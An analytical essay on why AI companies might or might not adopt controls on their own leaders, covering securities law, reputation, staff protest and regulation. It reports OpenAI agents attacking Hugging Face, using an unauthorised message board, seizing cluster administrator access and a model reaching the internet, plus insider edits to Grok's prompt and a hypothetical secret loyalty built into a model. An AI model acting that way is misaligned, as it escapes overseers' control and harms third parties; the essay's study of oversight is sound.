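A company can most easily avoid making a false statement about a control by saying nothing about it. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main rule against securities fraud, although they can sue over a half-truth. A company takes a legal risk if it announces that it logs all use of its unreleased models but exempts its founders. It could remove the risk by logging the founders' use too, but it could also just stop making the claim.

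Even a company's accurate statements can help someone suing it. A family suing OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco alleges that ChatGPT coached their daughter off her epilepsy medication before she died. OpenAI has not yet answered the claims in court. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family relies on OpenAI's published rules for its models, which ban reproducing copyrighted text more firmly than giving medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail" their daughter needed. A victim could make the same argument against a company whose written two-person rule exempted its founder.

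Leaders' own warnings about AI can also be used against them, so a cautious lawyer would advise them to say less. The advocacy groups that sued the five developers cited Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

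Kierans and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that thorough records reduce a careful company's liability, and cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good governance records did so in the nuclear industry. This is plausible for a company that already has strong controls, because it can prove that it took care. The prospect of lower liability gives a company with weak controls much less reason to improve, since a full record would mostly help the people suing it.

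Compulsory disclosure would make it harder for companies to stay silent about controls on their leaders. Since 2023, listed American companies have had to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks and how their boards oversee those risks. Anthropic will have to explain in general terms how it guards against hackers, but the rule does not clearly require it to disclose whether its founders can use unreleased models without supervision.

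If a company describes its controls, a leader's deliberate misuse is easier to prove as fraud than a careless mistake. An executive who signs a statement that the company logs everyone's model use may honestly believe it, even if the logging software has stopped working. A founder who had ordered his own exemption from logging could hardly claim to believe it. But investors could sue him only if the company had said something that his conduct made false, and they could recover little unless the share price fell when they learned what he had done.

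## Reputation with customers and the public

A company that describes the controls on its leaders risks a lawsuit if the description proves false. It may take that risk anyway, because customers and voters might trust it more.

### Which controls outsiders can believe

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers could learn something about a worker from a degree even if it taught nothing useful, as long as less able people found it harder to get one. Controls on leaders can work as signals in the same way. A control builds trust only if outsiders can see it, and if a leader who planned to abuse his position would give up more by accepting it than an honest leader would.

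Suppose two AI companies look identical to customers, but one chief executive would never misuse his company's models and the other intends to. Customers' trust would bring either company $100 million in extra business. A published policy against misuse costs $1 million, so both companies publish one and customers learn nothing from it. Having an outsider read the logs of the chief executive's model use costs $20 million in delays, and the dishonest chief executive would also have to give up misuse that he values at $150 million. If customers could see whether an outsider was reading the logs, only the honest chief executive would agree to this, and customers would be right to trust his company.

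Customers usually can't see this, so the honest company would pay $20 million for no reward, and it too would stop at the published policy. In general, an honest company gains from a control if *vR* > *K*, where *R* is the value of full trust, *v* is the share of that value the company can win with the evidence outsiders have, and *K* is what the control costs. A dishonest leader copies the control only if *vR* > *K* + *B*, where *B* is what he would have gained from misuse. Both conditions treat the company's money as the leader's own. An honest founder with a 1.5% cash-flow stake would receive only $1.2 million of the $80 million net gain, which may not make up for having someone read his prompts.

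Visible measures therefore help a company's reputation more than private ones, regardless of which constrain its leader more. A private control that works also produces bad news, because someone who reads a founder's logs will occasionally find something wrong. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Buie-Moltz quotes business professor Timothy Laseter on a similar problem with AI accidents. Laseter fears that companies will hide failures if reporting them brings automatic punishment.

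The chemical industry's experience suggests that customers may learn little about a company from a promise that is easy to make. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a published code of conduct called Responsible Care. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the code had no real penalties for members who fell short. The study doesn't show that the code made any company worse, since companies with bad records may have had more reason to join, but a customer who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been misled.

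### What leaders have said about being bound

Some leaders have cited limits on their own power as a reason for trust. In a 2023 interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg told Altman that he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him, according to Analytics India Magazine. He replied that they shouldn't. He added that he had no supervoting shares and said, "The board can fire me. I think that's important," according to Fast Company Middle East.

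The board did dismiss him that November, but staff and Microsoft forced it to take him back within days. His statement was right about the board's legal power but wrong about its practical power, though he may not have known this. At Davos two months later, he said that right after his dismissal he had not expected to return (Fortune, 2024). He had also said in 2023 that the board should become more democratic over time, until it included all of humanity, but OpenAI's directors still choose their own successors.

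Amodei went further in the January 2026 essay in which he called AI companies a tier of risk. He warned that they could "brainwash their massive consumer user base" and wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny", Axios reports. Anthropic's record since then is mixed. In June it proposed a testing regime modelled on American aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This would constrain Amodei's decisions about releases, but not his use of models inside the company. Anthropic's October prospectus opened its governance to far more scrutiny, as the law requires of any company selling shares to the public, but it also increased the founders' power by giving them 50.1% of the ordinary votes.

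On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, NPR's Bond reported in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*. This may reassure customers who share his aims, but they would have to rely on his judgement, and he could resist pressure to restrain him on the same grounds. He also hoped that Anthropic's success would inspire competitors to make the right choices on safety. Competitors will probably start by copying the measures that are cheap and easy to see.

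OpenAI has also warned about concentrated power. Its April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, described AI "controlled by, and benefiting only a few" as a failure (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* calls the paper an exercise in "corporate reputation management", at odds with the lobbying record of OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (August 2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team called concentration of power the most serious long-run risk and quoted James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back the powerful. Ball was giving his own views, mostly about states and whole companies. He does not discuss a company's published rules for its own chief executive, but Madison's doubt applies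 just as well to them.

Anthropic's scaling policy comes closer to naming capture by insiders, in its non-binding recommendation on restricting chief executives.

### Grok and its owner

The best-known case of a chatbot favouring its owner is xAI's Grok, which answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to disregard sources that mentioned misinformation by Musk or Donald Trump, according to All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*. xAI quickly reversed the change and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

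Early on 14 May 2025, somebody altered Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Musk, who was born there, had made his own claims about the treatment of white farmers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that two days later xAI issued a statement calling the change unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had bypassed the existing review process.

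xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without a review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not identify the culprit, as DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Musk had not commented publicly when Gonzales covered the episode for eWeek.

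The promised review would stop an engineer acting alone, but not Musk, who could openly ask for a change and would probably get it. Publishing the prompts was potentially a stronger control on him, because anyone could then spot an instruction in his favour, whoever had ordered it. But this works only if xAI publishes the prompt that Grok uses, and Musk can stop publication whenever he likes.

In July 2025, after Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, publication of its prompt let outsiders see a recently added line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted the line. Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the prompt that explained it. His best guess was that Grok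 had inferred that it should consult Musk's opinions because Musk owned xAI, which had built it. xAI then added an instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other compliments, and Musk blamed users for manipulating it with their prompts.

Nobody has shown that Musk ordered any of this. Published prompts could not settle the question, because a model can also pick up a bias in training, and xAI does not publish its training data.

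The complaints came mainly from users and journalists, though Altman also joked that he was sure xAI would soon provide a full and transparent explanation. Some large customers went ahead with deals anyway. Microsoft began to offer Grok through its cloud service on 19 May, five days after the prompt change, and the US Department of Defense awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million within a week of the Hitler posts. Both deals were presumably well advanced by then, so they are weak evidence that the buyers didn't care. They do show that neither buyer thought the episodes serious enough to withdraw.

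Embarrassment almost certainly caused the May measures, given how fast xAI announced them. The measures addressed xAI's own complaint about an unnamed employee.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI faced more powerful critics after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, members of Congress introduced two bills, one to give federal officials emergency powers over dangerous AI systems and the other to require independent audits and incident reports, according to Buie-Moltz. OpenAI reported that the attack had not affected customers' data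 or interrupted its products, which gave customers less to complain about.

OpenAI published a technical report in August. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), admits that an internal team had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. A monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day as OpenAI's report. Letting them investigate was a fairly credible signal, since a company with more to hide would have risked more by it. But they studied why the models misbehaved, rather than how OpenAI's leaders ran the company.

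The new controls also took time and computing power. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The controls require 20% more computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost directly to customers. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

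Nearly all of this constrains models and the staff who run them. The monitors look for agents that stray from their task, get around security or send sensitive information to the wrong place. An agent that compiled a file on a critic because Altman told it to would not be straying from its task. The 30-minute rule is a modest control on leadership because it could interrupt a training run that Altman wanted, but OpenAI's August post does not name the people who can approve a restart.

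OpenAI's account of its safety decisions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is similarly loose. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the Foundation's safety committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations. In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what Altman had promised.

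Less reassuringly, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in October, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling information but did not disclose the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was enforcing a sensible rule or punishing candour.

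Reputation was only one reason for OpenAI's new controls. OpenAI also had reason to protect its own systems, since its agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It attributed some of the changes to the capabilities of its forthcoming model, Astra. Outside pressure better explains why OpenAI disclosed so much. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter private.

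### What the public and business buyers ask for

Many Americans distrust AI companies. Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts it surveyed. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves. The second poll is more relevant to controls on leaders, but neither measured whether people would switch to a company that had stronger ones. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots despite this distrust. If the public judges the industry as a whole, a company that restricts its own chief executive takes on the full burden of doing so but shares the credit with its competitors.

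Business buyers check their suppliers more carefully. Many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses how a supplier protects customers' data. One criterion is that the board is independent of management and oversees internal controls, so buyers who request the report are indirectly checking on the supplier's leaders. But an auditor can assess this criterion from documents such as board minutes and directors' biographies, and the report covers the systems that handle customers' data, not a founder's use of unreleased models.

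IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for corporate security teams, finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and adds that OpenAI's report leaves open which governance structures the industry should adopt.

A corporate customer has two selfish reasons to ask about controls on an AI company's leaders. A bank that sends confidential documents to a model wants to know whether anyone at the AI company, including the founders, can read them. The bank also wants honest advice, and a model secretly loyal to a founder might not give it when the bank is deciding whether to lend to one of that founder's other businesses.

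Large customers could also make private controls profitable, because a bank or government department can ask to inspect in confidence what an AI company would never publish. In the earlier example, the honest company would gain from having its chief executive's logs read as soon as customers accounting for just over a fifth of the $100 million could check the arrangement themselves.

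## Safety-minded staff: hiring, protest and resignation

A company's staff can verify far more than its customers can, because they work on the models and sometimes see what the leaders do with them. Staff who want limits on their leaders can choose an employer that already accepts such limits, protest from inside, or leave. A company that refuses may have to pay more to hire people, put up with unrest, or lose researchers it cannot easily replace.

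### What refusing a control costs in pay

Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each and lets its founder use unreleased models unsupervised. If 200 of them object and want 15% more pay to stay, keeping them costs the company $30 million a year. Anthropic earned that much in about four hours in the third quarter of 2026. In general, the cost is *n* × *d* × *w*, where *n* is the number of researchers who object, *d* the extra pay they want as a fraction of their salary, and *w* the salary.

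In an earlier example, having an outsider read the chief executive's logs cost a company $20 million in delays. Saving $30 million in pay would justify that cost, although a founder with a 1.5% stake would receive only $150,000 of the $10 million net gain. The same saving would be far too small to justify the two-person approval rule that cost $5 billion.

The company may not have to pay the premium. Workers' preferences "don't always translate into prices", according to Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers*. If the company can find 200 equally good researchers who don't mind an unsupervised founder, it can hire them at the normal salary. But if it can't tell who objects and has to raise everyone's pay, the cost rises to $150 million.

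The cost is much higher if some of the researchers are irreplaceable. Suppose 20 of them leave no matter what the company offers, and this delays a new model by two weeks. If the delay costs a tenth of the company's revenue in those weeks, a company as large as Anthropic would lose about $260 million, almost nine times the pay premium for all 200 researchers.

Researchers can bargain by threatening to leave only if another employer offers something better. No leading AI company has said publicly that someone who doesn't answer to the founders reviews how they use its models, so a researcher who wants that oversight can't count on getting it by changing jobs.

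### Whether workers accept less pay for a better employer

Economists have measured how much pay workers give up for things they care about. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the offers that postdoctoral biologists each received from several firms. Firms that let their scientists publish research offered 25% less on average. The difference appears only in comparisons of offers to the same scientist, probably because the most able scientists get both more freedom and more money.

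Publishing also helps a scientist's career, so Stern's biologists may not have been acting on principle. *The Price of Silence*, a later study of the same trade-off, separated the two motives. Scientists who valued publishing mainly for their careers would give it up for a smaller pay rise than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted larger rises. If AI researchers are similar, those who object on principle would want more money to drop their objections, and the most able of them would want the most.

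Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, come closer to measuring ethical preferences. They asked 300 people to rate 95 industries for environmental sustainability, then compared wages using records of Sweden's private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. Workers in the most sustainable industries earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupations in other industries. The gap was about 5% for people who had worked in both kinds of industry. Shorter hours and faster promotion did not explain it. The main results cover only men, because the data on workers' abilities came from military enlistment tests.

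Krueger and colleagues also found that companies paid higher wages in years when they received bad press over their environmental, social or governance record. An AI company might likewise have to pay more after a scandal about its founder, but only if the press learned of it. Krueger and colleagues chose to study the environment partly because most people can judge an industry's pollution more easily than its governance. A job applicant would find it even harder to learn whether a founder had exempted himself from the logs.

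If researchers felt as strongly about unsupervised founders as Swedish workers apparently do about the environment, the 200 objectors would cost the company $10 million to $16 million a year. At Stern's 25%, they would cost $50 million a year, less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue.

### Where AI researchers choose to work

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recent hires, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio of moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic was almost 11 to 1.

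The retention figures don't fit well with an explanation Anthropic's supporters could give, that researchers reward a company with a stronger mission and better governance. Google DeepMind kept nearly as many people as Anthropic, even though two founders control its parent company. OpenAI kept far fewer and did little better than Meta, even though a charity's directors could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive and nobody can remove Mark Zuckerberg from Meta against his will.

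The figures on job moves are more striking, but TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that SignalFire itself expected some of the gap because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". The retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when all these companies were much smaller. By mid-2026 researchers were moving in several directions. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that within a month Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

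The effect of pay is also hard to separate from the effect of mission. In 2025 Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's enormous offers to individual researchers, arguing that this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, and said that his staff were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. They may have stayed for the mission, but anyone who foresaw even a small part of Anthropic's later growth also had a strong financial reason to stay. Its value rose from around $20 billion in 2024 to around $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times. Meta may have offered so much to compensate researchers for working under Zuckerberg, or because its models had fallen so far behind.

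Anthropic's prospectus sends mixed signals to applicants who care about safety. Mowshowitz reads it as claiming a grand mission while playing down both the dangers of AI and how much the company would sacrifice to avoid them. A prospectus has to appeal to investors, so its framing may reveal little about how Anthropic recruits. It does suggest the company thought a mission that required sacrifices would put investors off.

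Many AI researchers say in surveys that they worry about their field, but that doesn't mean they want their bosses constrained. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but low trust in Facebook. Most respondents in both surveys worked outside today's leading AI companies, and they weren't asked what they would give up to work under a chief executive whose decisions others could block.

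### Protests at Google

The best-known successful staff protest was at Google. In 2018 employees learned that the company was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later, Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

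After the pledge, Pichai could not sign another such contract without breaking a public promise. But no outside body could enforce the pledge, and Google's leaders could rewrite it. They removed it in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, citing global competition over AI. Protest had also become riskier by then. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

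Another protest at Google targeted its leaders more directly. In November 2018 about 20,000 employees walked out after *The New York Times* reported that the company had paid a senior executive $90 million when he left over an accusation of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The organisers wanted an employee representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, which kept such disputes out of court. Google quickly dropped forced arbitration for sexual harassment claims, a change that could expose an executive's misconduct. It did not put an employee on the board, which would have given staff some power over who ran the company.

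In early 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter on military AI after Anthropic refused the government's terms. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Coordination between companies makes it harder for a leader to claim that a competitor would do the work anyway. But these signatories wanted their leaders to stand up to a customer, which the leaders could have done without accepting any new check on themselves.

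### OpenAI's president and his political donations

OpenAI staff have objected to how one of the company's leaders used his money. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that at a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links to the super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports from internal messages that on 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a post on the company's political activity before OpenAI published it.

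The post stated that OpenAI did not direct the super PAC or know about its operations, which reassured some employees. But the statement did not limit how OpenAI's president could spend his own fortune. Seven employees responded by giving more than $215,000 to a rival group that supports stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave.

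### Three dismissals and the case for a union

Staff who protest must also worry about their jobs. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones because it suspected them of leaking secrets about the design of its models, and it found that some of them had set their messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. The team would have found it much harder to ask Altman, who runs the company, for his phone.

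OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny leaking to the press and say they never received a written explanation. They had been warning colleagues about new model designs that would be harder for people to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two of its advisory bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Twenty Democratic members of Congress then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

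Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that staff protect themselves by organising. American labour law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, so a company cannot lawfully dismiss them for making joint demands about working conditions, which could include whistleblower protections and audits. The law would not protect a strike over a risk to the public that did not affect the strikers' work, but the essay argues that companies would rarely dare to dismiss dozens of top researchers at once. If leaders ordered staff to build a model that was harder to monitor because a rival was about to build one, the union could ask the rival's union to refuse as well.

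Unionising is probably the most promising way for staff to win a control on leadership, because they could bargain for a specific one, such as a right to report to independent directors, and strike if the company withdrew it. However, American labour law generally excludes managers and supervisors from its protections for organising, and these may include many of the senior researchers with the most bargaining power. No union has yet tried this at a leading AI company.

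### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint action by AI companies' staff had their leaders' support. On 28 July 2026 employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it had 1,224 signatories by the next day. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

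Signatories did not have to defy anyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In the statement, the signatories asked for tools that governments might use later, rather than an immediate slowdown, and did not mention who controls the companies. They also noted that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A chief executive could cite that pressure to refuse a limit that his rivals had not accepted.

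Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the statement by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. The true gap in opinion may be smaller, since the statement spread through personal contacts and the estimate relies on LinkedIn for the number of employees. Even at Anthropic, the share was far below the 96% of OpenAI's staff who demanded Altman's return in November 2023. Fear of reprisal probably deterred some people even when their leaders supported the statement, since 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day.

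Leaders supported the demands in 2023 and 2026, so neither episode shows whether staff would unite against a chief executive who opposed them. The 2018 protest over Project Maven is better evidence that staff can do this, but it involved a single contract that Google could easily afford to lose.

### What OpenAI's departing staff won in 2024

People who leave a company can say things that current staff cannot, unless the company has paid them to stay silent. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left OpenAI. Leike said that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and the company dissolved their team. Leike soon joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, did the same that August. Fortune (2024) reported speculation that Altman was driving people away.

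The same month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI power over such shares. Within days, OpenAI promised not to take back earned shares and released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it.

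Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in June that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies "accountable to the public", The Hill reported. They asked all the companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support a culture in which staff could speak openly.

OpenAI's retreat is the clearest case of departing staff weakening a leader's position. Former employees who knew about misconduct by OpenAI's leaders could now speak out without giving up their shares, but the change did not let them reveal confidential information or give anyone the power to stop a leader. The departures may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to set up its safety committee later that month.

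### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

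Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received his first shares, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of its models, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This makes his sincerity easy to believe. But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. He objected to the pressure of the race, urged fellow researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested that companies agree to slow down, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

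As far as outsiders can tell, his resignation led to no new limit on Anthropic's leaders. The next month the company published a prospectus that gave its founders 50.1% of ordinary votes. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out any slowdown that the rest of the industry does not share. Coxon protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

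A resignation puts more pressure on leaders when the person leaving knows something specific about them. Sutskever and Mira Murati, for example, gave their most damaging evidence against Altman under oath after they had left OpenAI, though he kept his job.

### When leaving makes misconduct easier

Resignations can help a leader by removing the people most likely to object. Suppose a founder needs three engineers from a team of 20 to build a secret loyalty into a model, and eight of the 20 would report him. If he picks three at random, he has about a 19% chance of avoiding all eight. If five of the eight resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who would keep quiet, his chance rises to about 60%. A real founder would choose his helpers more carefully, so even eight objectors might not stop him, but having many objectors on the team would make it harder for him to judge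 whom to trust.

A researcher with evidence of misconduct may do more good by taking it to a director and, if nothing happens, leaving and speaking out. If she is only uneasy, she may do more good by staying, especially if her job would let her notice misconduct later. The case for staying assumes that she will still be willing to object after several more years of working with the same people.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, is more optimistic about objecting from inside. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep people. He cites a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had circulated privately, that would have made it very hard for a government to stop a company's dangerous training run. After heavy criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode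 state laws. By Wiblin's account, the promised changes would still not let states halt training, so critics had won a concession on a point that mattered less to Anthropic's freedom of action.

### Shares, automation and trust

Staff who own shares lose money when a scandal lowers the share price. If an engineer owns $5 million of shares and the price falls by 10% after she exposes the founder, she loses $500,000. But if she expects the misconduct to come out eventually and do more damage, she would rather stop it early. Shares therefore give staff a reason to support cheap controls that prevent scandals, but also to keep quiet about misconduct that has already happened. At Anthropic, employees' Class E shares also make them potential allies of the founders against the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

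AI that does research will probably weaken staff's bargaining position. If AI agents could do half the work of the 20 researchers in the earlier example, losing those researchers would delay the model by one week instead of two and cost the company about $130 million instead of $260 million. Mowshowitz describes this kind of automation as Anthropic's core business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. The few researchers who still direct the agents might each become harder to replace, but a leader could choose them for their loyalty. Staff who want a lasting control on leadership therefore have good reason to bargain for it soon.

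Some of the staff who worry most about AI may push least for controls on their leaders because they trust those leaders. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Someone with these views could reasonably use their influence to advance safety research rather than to limit a chief executive they consider honest.

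He may be right about Amodei. But Amodei could change or be replaced, and staff have more influence over a leader who cares what they think of him than over one who has stopped caring. Employees who trust their chief executive can also ask for a control without accusing him of anything. Anthropic's staff could start by asking whether the company's planned central records of AI development will cover the founders, and who will read them.

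## Adopting controls ahead of regulation

Staff, investors and customers can ask an AI company for a control that no law requires. The company may also adopt one because it expects a law soon. Its reason for acting early affects how strong the control is likely to be.

### Why a company would not wait

A company can save money by adopting controls before a law requires them. Tamper-proof records of everyone's model use might cost $20 million to build while engineers are still designing the company's systems, and $60 million to add in a hurry after a law passes. If running them for two years before the law took effect cost another $10 million, the company would spend $30 million to avoid spending $60 million, which makes financial sense only if it thinks the law is more than 50% likely. In general, building early saves money on average if *C* + *r* < *qL*, where *C* is the cost of building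 now, *r* is the cost of running the control until the law arrives, *q* is the chance that it arrives, and *L* is the cost of building late. A control built for this reason should work, because an inspector may test it, but it will cover only what the company expects the law to cover. If legislators talk only about engineers and AI agents, this incentive won't lead the company to log the founder's model use.

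Other companies act to prevent a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000. Campaigners need effort to get a law passed, so an industry has to do only enough to make the rest not worth fighting for. If a law would be worth 100 to campaigners and winning it would take effort worth 30, voluntary measures worth slightly more than 70 will stop them. If winning would take effort worth 80, measures worth slightly more than 20 are enough. Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states where environmental groups had more members, which fits the model. A law to constrain AI companies' leaders would be hard to win, because outsiders rarely see leaders' misconduct and so have little to campaign about. The model therefore predicts that companies trying to prevent such a law will adopt weak controls on their leaders, which they may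 drop once the threat of a law has passed.

A company that wants to shape a law has more reason to make its control work, because legislators often copy existing practice. The main duty in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the largest developers had already published theirs. Large companies also get more chances to explain their practices to officials. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they met officials at the White House in August 2026 to discuss the regulation of frontier models, under rules that the government kept private, which annoyed smaller labs. The resulting law will probably omit any control that the large companies don't have.

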